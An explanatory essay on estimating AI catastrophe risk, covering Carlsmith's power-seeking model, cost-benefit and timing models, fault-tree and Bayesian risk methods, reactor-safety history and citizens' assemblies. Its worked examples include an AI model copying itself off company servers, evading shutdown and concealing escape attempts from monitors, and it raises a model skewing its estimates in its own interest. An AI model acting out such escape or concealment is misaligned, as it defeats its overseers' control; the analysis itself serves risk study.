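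Vague wording can also make neglect harder to notice. "Low probability, high impact" describes both asteroids and AI. Greaves and MacAskill cite a chance of 1 in 150 million that an undetected asteroid more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth in the next century. Their deliberately low figure for an AI catastrophe, 1 in 1,000, is 150,000 times as high. In 2020 the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus was spending less than $30 million a year on it. The ratio compares an estimate based on astronomers' surveys with a judgement about AI, so nobody should take it literally. But someone who thinks the spending was about right can now say how much too high the AI figure would have to be.

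### Ord's estimates and Carlsmith's model

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 6. He gave AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and all natural hazards together 1 in 10,000. These were one philosopher's credences, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. According to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Ord reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% chance that it would lead to catastrophe.

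Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, broke the problem into more steps. His report covers only one kind of AI catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power for themselves and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. It leaves out, for example, cases in which people use AI to seize power. The systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They would also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

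| Condition, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier conditions | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
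| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication is correct. The product of the first four probabilities gives a chance of more than 1 in 8 that AI systems seeking power cause over $1 trillion of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thought humanity would more likely than not contain a failure on that scale, so he gave the fifth condition only 40%.

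In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the six conditions. The product doubles if each 65% rises to 74%, the 80% to 91% and each 40% to 46%. These changes are surprisingly small, and few people could say with confidence that their credence was 40% and not 46%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every condition, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% with Carlsmith's mood.

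Splitting a forecast into steps can also bias it downward. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so each extra step lowers the product. They may also fail to imagine fully that the earlier steps have happened, and so set the later probabilities too low. Carlsmith checked for this by rebuilding the argument with three conditions, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits the check is weak, because he was by then used to the longer version. He adds that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues already worried about it. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have similarly criticised the whole field as too narrow.

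The steps are still more useful than the total. A critic who thinks companies will spot dangerous systems in testing can lower the third probability, and one who thinks governments will react well to a disaster can lower the fifth. But the estimates may not be accurate enough to act on.

### Models that don't depend on a vast future

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is anywhere near 5%, people have ample reason to prevent one for their own sake. Shulman and Thornley think governments should justify prevention on those grounds rather than longtermist ones. They say a government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations would raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, and perhaps build sealed underground colonies to remove tiny risks, and that voters would soon throw it out.

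Shulman and Thornley use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety. Their example is a ten-year, $400 billion package against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Because such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of half a percentage point, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

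This calculation supports spending to prevent catastrophes in general more directly than spending on AI safety. AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, and Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-point cut in risk by calling it a low bar, without estimating how much of it each programme would contribute. On their most cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI alone would be worth spending if it cut the risk by about 1 in 65,000. To justify that spending, a sceptic who puts the whole risk at 1 in 10,000 would have to believe that the money could remove about 15% of it.

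In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. In his simplest model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". Americans' choices about risk suggest that they value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10%, so society should continue using it. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, and society should stop at once.

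As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to further growth, so at some point society should stop running the AI even at the 1% risk. That point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If well-being has a ceiling, as in another formula that economists commonly use, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy, that if AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk could rise from 4% to 25% or more.

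The number of people drops out of Jones's equation, because everyone who would lose from extinction would also gain from growth. The discount rate drops out too, because the higher living standards last for ever. A vast future therefore doesn't favour caution by itself. It favours caution in Greaves and MacAskill's comparison because they count only the near-term benefits of bednets, the alternative to reducing risk.

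In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also weighs AI's dangers against its benefits, this time for people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now living will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by ending ageing. Launching it at once would raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years comes to 42 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

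Bostrom then adds the option of delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20% and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. A 3% discount rate lengthens these delays to 2.6 and 11.3 years. In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system ready to study, so the best plan is often to build that system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment.

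The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, finds this accelerationism abhorrent. His reaction is understandable, since hardly anyone would swap 40 fairly secure years for a 3% chance of 1,400. Bostrom himself notes that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this. Bostrom also says he has left out the interests of future generations.

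That omission matters more than any of the probabilities. When the risk is near 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile in the basic timing model only if it cuts the risk by about two percentage points. By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people die each year. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a longtermist who accepts the estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives would delay a year to cut the risk by 1 in 1.6 million. People who agree on every probability could therefore differ by a factor of tens of thousands on how much risk reduction justifies a delay.

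### How long would the future last?

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that high estimates of present risk are hard to reconcile with a vast future. Suppose the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, slightly above Ord's 1 in 6. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving one century, 64% of surviving two, and so on, for an expected future of only four centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would add one century to that, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one. On these assumptions, and with ten billion lives a century, Greaves and MacAskill's 1-in-100,000 cut in risk saves about 0.05 lives per $100. AI safety then saves twice as many lives per dollar as bednets, instead of 4,000 times as many.

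Bostrom's 2013 calculation has the same difficulty in a more extreme form. Humanity would have to survive for ten million centuries to reach his figure of 10¹⁶ lives. Even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long would require an average extinction risk below about 2 in a million per century.

Longtermists usually reply that the present is a "time of perils", in which humanity has dangerous technology but not yet the wisdom or institutions to handle it. If humanity survives this period, the risk may fall sharply and stay low. One possible reason is that a safe superintelligence might help to prevent wars and counter engineered diseases. Thorstad doubts that the risk would fall far enough, since an expected future of a million years requires a risk of only about 1 in 10,000 per century. But longtermists don't need to be sure that it would. Someone with a 10% credence in such a fall can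 expect at least 1,000 centuries, which brings the estimate for AI safety back to about 10 lives per $100. The dispute is then about how much credence to give an optimistic story about the far future.

### Long shots and rough estimates

Expected-value arguments that rely on small credences in huge outcomes face an objection that philosophers call fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. Greaves and MacAskill consider this objection one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

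One reply is that every alternative has strange results too. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas considered a series of gambles, each slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but with a much bigger prize. They showed that anyone with consistent preferences who refuses the last gamble must, somewhere along the series, refuse a tiny drop in probability however large the prize becomes. The other reply is that society's chances of preventing an AI catastrophe aren't that small. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing one, while people sensibly wear helmets against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride. This reply works for governments and large companies, but less well for a donor with $10,000, whose chance of making the difference may be one in billions. It also doesn't address the tiny credences behind the figure of 10²⁴ lives.

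Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a different problem in 2011. Even an unbiased estimate contains error, and an extraordinary result is more likely than an ordinary one to be large because of error. A careful person therefore combines the estimate with what they already know about similar projects, giving rougher estimates less weight. Suppose that projects typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, give or take 1, and that an analyst estimates 1,000 for a new one. If the analyst's typical error is 10, the adjusted estimate is about 11. If it is 1,000, the adjusted estimate is 1.001, barely more than for a typical project.

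Karnofsky's example assumes that the value of projects follows a bell curve, which makes a project a thousand times better than average practically impossible. The eradication of smallpox suggests that a few projects are that good, and if so, a high estimate should count for more. Greaves and MacAskill can also reply that they had already adjusted their estimate by using 0.1% for the AI risk when expert opinion ranged from 1% to 10%. But they had no comparable range of opinion for the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes, so that figure is the most vulnerable to Karnofsky's argument. Karnofsky later made AI risk the centre of his work.

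## Engineering risk models for advanced AI

Other modellers multiply probabilities step by step, as Carlsmith did, but do not appeal to the far future. They want developers to assess AI as engineers assess reactors and aircraft, and they measure harm in deaths or dollars, often over a single year. American aviation rules require that failures that would stop a plane from flying and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites that rule and argues that quantified models would let regulators and developers enforce similar limits for AI.

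At present AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds for cyberattacks in the companies' safety frameworks. One of Microsoft's thresholds is "meaningful uplift" to a low- or medium-skilled attacker's ability to carry out highly disruptive attacks. xAI had no threshold for cyberattacks and relied on a "basic refusal policy". Jackson and her co-authors criticise many of the thresholds for being only weakly connected to evidence. A capability is a source of risk, but the damage also depends on how many attackers use it, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves.

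### Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers define a risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Bartel (2016) calls these questions the risk triplet in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the American nuclear regulator. Modellers mainly use diagrams to set out the answers.

A fault tree starts with the accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the accident is that a copy of an AI model gets out of the company's computers and the company fails to shut it down. Both events are necessary. A copy can get out either because the model copies itself or because a thief steals it. Where every cause is necessary, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. Where any one cause is enough, the analyst multiplies the chances that each cause does not happen and subtracts the result from 1. If self-copying has a 2%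 chance and theft a 5% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that a copy gets out is 1 − (0.98 × 0.95), or 6.9%. If the company then has a 50% chance of failing to shut it down, the chance of the accident is about 3.5%. A better shutdown procedure would reduce the risk from both self-copying and theft, because neither leads to the accident unless the shutdown fails.

An event tree starts with the first event and works forwards. Once the copy is out, the monitoring system either raises an alarm or doesn't, and staff either shut the copy down or don't. Suppose the alarm sounds 60% of the time, and staff succeed 80% of the time after an alarm and 5% of the time without one. The copy survives with probability (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.95), which is the 50% in the fault tree. About three-quarters of that probability comes from missed alarms, so the company should probably fix the monitoring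 before it trains the staff.

Both kinds of tree can mislead when failures share a cause. Suppose a company runs two monitoring systems, and each misses 12.5% of escape attempts. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same attempt only 1.6% of the time. But a model that is good at concealment would probably fool both. A Bayesian network can represent this shared cause. It is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is good at concealment. If it is, each system misses 80% of attempts, and if it isn't, each misses 5%. Each system still misses 12.5% on average, but the chance that both miss is now 6.6%, about four times as high. Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities when they get new evidence. If staff discover an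 attempt that one system missed, the chance that the model is good at concealment rises from 10% to 64%.

### A worked example

Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying how often people try something harmful, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. They do this once for a world without AI help and once for a world with it. The table uses invented numbers to apply the method to ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment.

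| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 200 | 300 |
| Step 1: get into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Step 2: reach the important machines | 50% | 60% |
| Step 3: avoid detection | 40% | 50% |
| Step 4: lock the files and the backups | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 4.5% |
| Successes per year | 4 | 13.5 |
| Harm per success | $5 million | $6 million |
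| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $81 million |

The expected harm quadruples even though no input rises by more than half, which is a good reason not to judge an AI model by one capability at a time. A defender can also use the table to choose which step to make harder. In a simple chain, halving the chance of success at any step halves the expected harm, so the defender can pick the cheapest one.

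The uncertainties multiply too. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the six inputs in the right-hand column is correct to within a factor of 1.5. If all six are too high by that much, the expected harm is $7 million, and if all six are too low, it is about $920 million. Analysts usually estimate the overall range with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and 90% of the results fall between roughly $30 million and $220 million. If a single misjudgement causes all the errors, such as a belief that the AI is less capable than it is, they don't cancel, and the range is the full $7 million to $920 million.

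### Getting the numbers

In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published three papers on how to build such models. In the paper that sets out the method, Murray and colleagues sort cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack, which gives 560 combinations, and model a small selection. They estimate the risk without AI from historical records, then ask experts how much AI would change it.

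For each step, an expert looks at a task from a standard test of hacking skill and imagines that it is the hardest task an AI model can reliably solve. The expert then estimates the chance that an attacker with that model would complete the step. The experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and revise them. The team repeats this for about five tasks of rising difficulty so that it can convert a new model's test score into a risk estimate without starting again.

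Experts can spend up to a month of part-time work on one risk model, so the team also had a language model play the roles of five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two groups of human experts. This is only mildly reassuring, because the two human groups differed from each other. To test a human reviewer, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent him. He objected to all three, which shows that he was paying attention but not that the other nine were right.

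Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method and found that AI raised the risk across the types of attack they modelled. In some cases it made attackers more capable, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part.

The method is still far from assessing the risk of AI catastrophe. Murray and colleagues hope to extend it to biological weapons and loss of control, but loss of control has no history without AI to serve as a baseline. They also say that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, and so probably understate the total risk when a few rare events cause most of the damage. Those events matter most to anyone worried about extinction, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling them separately.

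*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes a broader and rougher approach. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet break a large AI model into parts this way. The model may also fail in ways its makers never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to analysing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

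In this method, assessors choose probability bands, which may each cover a factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. The assessor reviews the AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and looks for harm from its competence as well as from its mistakes. The assessor then traces each path to harm, records the assumptions, and gives the result a likelihood band and one of six severity levels, the highest being global catastrophe. A report card brings the results together.

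Bands are a more honest way to express such guesses than a single figure like Carlsmith's 5.1%, but they can be too wide to settle a decision. In the release example at the start, the break-even chance of catastrophe was about 1 in 1,800. A band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 contains that figure, so the company couldn't decide from the band whether to wait.

In the third SaferAI paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) question how much risk management should rely on probabilities. They looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed tests. An airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's submarine safety programme doesn't accept probabilistic estimates as grounds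 for certification, because nobody can verify them.

Touzet and colleagues want fixed guarantees for the worst AI risks, whose probability they say "must be zero". This is a stricter standard than the other industries meet. The take-off test shows that an aircraft can survive one particular failure, but the chance of a crash remains above zero. Touzet and colleagues admit that nobody can offer even that sort of guarantee for current AI models, and they call for research into systems that developers can prove safe.

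### Two proposals and a workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. It compares SaferAI's scenario-based method with Jackson and Raman's January proposal, which uses Bayesian networks to set thresholds.

| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian networks for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| What the modeller draws | The steps of one attack, by one type of attacker on one type of target | The causes and defences that together determine a threat |
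| Main result | Expected yearly harm, with a range | The probability that a threat crosses a set limit |
| Main use | Finding where a safeguard would help most | Triggering a pause or an audit |
| Main weakness | It omits attacks that nobody chose to model | It needs a great many probabilities and cannot show feedback loops |

The number of probabilities grows quickly with the number of causes. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them, and there is little data to estimate them. Feedback is also a problem, because attackers and defenders respond to each other but the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop. The two proposals are closer than the table suggests, because Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network to combine their estimates, with small trees inside it. Murray helped write the workshop report, so the comparison comes from the people who made the proposals.

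The hardest problem the workshop left open is how to check a model of an event that has never happened. Modellers can check only parts of such a model, for example by giving novice hackers an AI system and seeing whether they improve as much as experts predicted. They can also vary each input to see how much it affects the result. A model can pass all these checks and still leave out the path that leads to the disaster.

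Participants thought that many current methods give a lower bound on the risk, because they leave out some scenarios. If the lower bound is above the limit, a regulator has good grounds to block a release. If it is below the limit, the regulator has learned much less, because the missing scenarios might raise the total above the limit. A company that wants to show that its model is safe needs an upper bound, which is much harder to produce.

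Most current risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, and estimating every relationship could add more uncertainty than it removes. Simulated experts are a separate concern because they are built on the same kind of technology whose risks they are estimating, and a more capable AI model might give answers that serve its own interests.

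The participants expected to need several models, just as climate scientists use several. Two models might give very different estimates of the yearly damage and still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most. That result would be enough to decide where to spend money on defence, but not whether a system is safe enough to release.

### Who builds and checks the models?

Some participants thought AI developers should build at least the basic risk models, and that outside evaluators should then challenge or extend them with independent information. No evaluator should audit a model for a company it also advises. Participants supported sharing broad findings widely while limiting sensitive details to trusted technical bodies, because a detailed account of how an attack could succeed would also help attackers. They wanted legal protection for people who disclose a danger before there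 is a fix.

These ideas are sensible, but the workshop didn't settle who would pay, appoint or overrule the evaluators. It also noted that broad participation might make the process more legitimate but make agreement harder to reach. An extended peer community would want to see the details, because outsiders who see only the findings cannot check the assumptions behind them.

The European Union has begun to require risk models before experts have agreed on how to build them. Signatories to its Code of Practice that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models are asked to model and estimate systemic risks. The risks named in the code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, doesn't define them. One company could submit a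 Bayesian network with full ranges and another a few written scenarios with rough ratings, and both could argue they had complied. A regulator would struggle to tell which company's AI was more dangerous.

### How the method did with reactors

Nuclear engineers faced the same lack of data. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran plutonium reactors for the American government, suggested breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes and estimating the probability of each. Within eight months the company found it couldn't get realistic estimates. Bartel reports that its staff had trouble imagining every path to failure, and that the statisticians didn't know reactors and the engineers didn't know statistics. Participants in the 2026 workshop similarly complained that few people know both AI and the fields in which it might do harm.

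By 1972 engineers had fault trees, a method from a missile programme, and the government tried again. A team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent three years and about $4 million on the problem. Commercial reactors of the type it studied had run for some 200 reactor-years without a melted core. That record was too short to rule out confidently a rate of one melt every 70 reactor-years, which would mean more than one a year among 100 reactors. The team therefore had to build its estimate from the failure rates of smaller parts.

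The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to its executive summary, an American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. The summary gave the probabilities a margin of error of only a factor of five either way, and its charts counted deaths soon after an accident but not later cancers. The team left it to "a broader segment of society" to judge whether the risk was acceptable.

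In September 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the study's basic method but thought the study had understated its margins of error. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the problem cut back the emergency cooling. Touzet and colleagues explain that the older approach of testing a design against a short list of severe accidents had struggled to predict such combinations of equipment failure and human error. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says that the study had identified the weaknesses that led to the accident, and that this restored the study's credibility.

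The accident supported the study's list of weaknesses more than its numbers. At 1 in 20,000, even 100 reactors would have had less than a 2% chance of a core melt between the study's publication and the accident. Even at five times that rate, the upper limit of the study's stated margin, the chance would have been below 10%. One accident can't prove a probability wrong, but this one fits Lewis's criticism. The Union of Concerned Scientists has also accused reactor risk studies of assuming that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows.

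Reactor modellers had advantages that AI modellers lack. The physics of reactors is well understood, and engineers could apply what they had learned to the dozens of similar plants still running after 1979. Even so, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not issue a policy statement endorsing probabilistic risk assessment until 1995, and it still combines the results with engineering judgement and fixed safety requirements.

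## The democratic case for citizens' assemblies on AI

Rasmussen's team calculated the risk from reactors and left society to judge whether it was acceptable. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) want the public involved earlier, because they think researchers' values affect what researchers count as a risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp were criticising their own field, existential risk, which they studied at leading centres in Oxford and Cambridge respectively. They republished the paper as a book chapter with few changes (Cremer and Kemp, 2024).

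Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, a combination of beliefs they find in the field's best-known books, including Ord's *The Precipice*. The first is transhumanism, the view that there is value in people becoming, or giving way to, beings with longer and richer lives. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, no matter who enjoys it or when. The third is the strong longtermism that Greaves and MacAskill defend. Cremer and Kemp accept that few writers endorse every part and that an unpopular view can be true, but they think it risky for a field that speaks for all of humanity to rely on one rare moral outlook.

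### Values inside the definition

Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers extinction and also the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, roughly the greatest feasible control over nature, as one form of that loss. Cremer and Kemp point out that this definition puts another billion years of fair and sustainable human life without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree.

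Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, looks more neutral. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object to this order because people need some idea of a good future before they can say which events would ruin it. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but someone who cares most about equality or virtue might not. Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's definition at least lets readers see its values and reject them.

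The objection has little force against worries about human extinction, which Cremer and Kemp agree almost everyone wants to avoid, but much more when people must decide what to give up for safety. For example, many people would see a permanent ban on superintelligence as a safeguard, but under Bostrom's definition it would be an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity from reaching technological maturity.

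### When the cure is dangerous

Cremer and Kemp also worry about response risk, meaning the harm people do while trying to prevent a disaster. Their main example is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world" paper, which imagines a technology so destructive and easy to use that civilisation could survive only under extreme surveillance. Everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, watched by "freedom officers" who could send in the police. In an earlier paper, Bostrom argued that countries might sometimes be justified in striking first against a state developing a technology that threatened extinction.

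Bostrom was describing what might be necessary if such a technology appeared, not asking any government to hand out tags. Cremer and Kemp reply that he published the paper in a policy journal, included a box of policy implications, and promoted the idea in a popular talk. An aspiring autocrat could quote the idea and leave out its conditions.

History supports Cremer and Kemp's concern that fear of catastrophe can concentrate power. Fear of nuclear war led the United States to give its president sole power to launch a nuclear attack, and it helped to justify far more official secrecy. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. That evidence is weaker, because a government may use emergency powers when its response is already failing. A leader can also justify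 such powers by the need to protect present voters, without appealing to 10¹⁶ future lives. But the techno-utopian approach makes such powers easier to justify, because with so much future value at stake, almost no sacrifice looks too large.

Another of their complaints describes the field less well now than it did in 2021. They wrote then that the field treated stopping a technology as nearly impossible and preferred to develop protective technologies faster. They cited a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification as evidence that countries can give up a line of research. Five years later, Lifland's forecasters want to pause AI research, and in Bostrom's own timing models the best choice is often to pause before deployment.

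Cremer and Kemp propose four reforms. Researchers would study the chance of extinction separately from the ethics of extinction and of different futures, and state their moral and factual assumptions openly. They would borrow methods from climate science and disaster planning, which examine how exposed and vulnerable a society is as well as the hazard. Finally, the field would recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs, and send its policy recommendations to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens for approval. Requiring that approval would give the public a veto, which the extended peer community of post-normal science doesn't have.

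### What effective altruists replied

Many researchers of existential risk belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. On the movement's online forum, some argued that people with very different moral views would reach similar priorities. This is a good answer to the charge that worry about AI catastrophe depends on a fringe philosophy. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case, for instance, rests mainly on the benefits to Americans alive today. But people who agree that a catastrophe is worth preventing may still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it, as Bostrom's figures on delay showed.

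Others replied that a field may specialise without being representative, just as nobody expects cancer researchers to be a cross-section of the population or to hire colleagues who think cancer unimportant. This reply works as long as the specialists stick to research, but Cremer and Kemp argue that they don't. By 2021 the specialists' ideas had appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General, and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had referred to Ord. The reply also doesn't address Cremer and Kemp's argument that a more varied group would make fewer mistakes.

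One critic asked whether Cremer and Kemp would call an independent central bank illegitimate, and whether a charitable foundation should let a global assembly choose its grants by majority vote. A defender of their paper answered that democracy means more than electing a government every few years. The central bank example may in fact support the democratic case. In Britain, elected politicians set the inflation target and the bank's experts choose the interest rate. A similar arrangement for AI would let the public set the acceptable level of risk and leave engineers to judge whether a model meets it.

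None of these replies deals with the fear of surveillance and emergency powers. The best answer would be for researchers to commit to submitting drastic proposals for public approval, which is roughly what Cremer and Kemp asked for.

### The race as a stag hunt

Cremer and Kemp took their definition of democracy from the political theorist Hélène Landemore. In September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's first essay, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, proposed a global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI. They note that by then Elon Musk had replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's call, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to support an international slowdown.

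They attribute the failure to slow down to a race among American companies within a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so ending it would remove the best excuse for the race among companies.

Landemore and Tang think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people see in them, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay in place. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so one will leave only after losing faith that the others will stay. In the AI race, the stag is a pace slow enough for safety, and the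 hare is the lead that one company or country can take by racing on.

Whether they are right depends partly on how dangerous each side thinks racing is. In a simple example with two rival developers, leaving danger aside, each gets 10 points if both slow down and 8 if both race. If only one races, it gets 12 points and the other gets 4. But if anyone races, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each developer loses 400 points. The expected values, in rounded points, are as follows.

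| | Developer who puts the chance at 1% | Developer who puts it at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 8 | 12 |
| Both race | 4 | 8 |
| It slows down alone | 0 | 4 |

The worried developer is in a stag hunt and should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The sceptic is in a prisoner's dilemma and should race whatever its rival does, so no assurance about the rival will give it a reason to slow down. With these numbers, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe reaches 1 in 200. Landemore and Tang's remedy therefore assumes that the main players already think the risk is fairly high.

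*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. It also reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, telling reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins." An assembly might close some of that gap between the public and its government. But it is harder to support a slowdown while China races on.

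Trust is also harder when more companies are involved. Six companies signed the White House accord. If a slowdown works only when all six keep to it, and each of the other five is independently 90% likely to do so, a company can be only 59% confident that all five will. That is below the two-thirds that the worried developer needs.

### A witness that every side trusts

Landemore and Tang argue that the players in a stag hunt need assurance more than coercion, and that they don't need a world government to provide it. Assurance requires a way to check whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace, and a witness whom all the parties believe. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the checking. But a Chinese official has little reason to trust an evaluator hired by an American company, and an American official would feel the same about one from a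 Chinese ministry.

Landemore and Tang want the witness to be an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and national governments. Selecting members by lot would help, because neither the US nor the Chinese government would choose them and no company could court them years in advance. The assembly would still depend on technical evaluators, since most members couldn't tell from logs whether a training run broke the rules. It would be most useful if it appointed those evaluators and set the thresholds they apply, which would remove the conflict of interest that makes evaluators hired by companies hard to trust.

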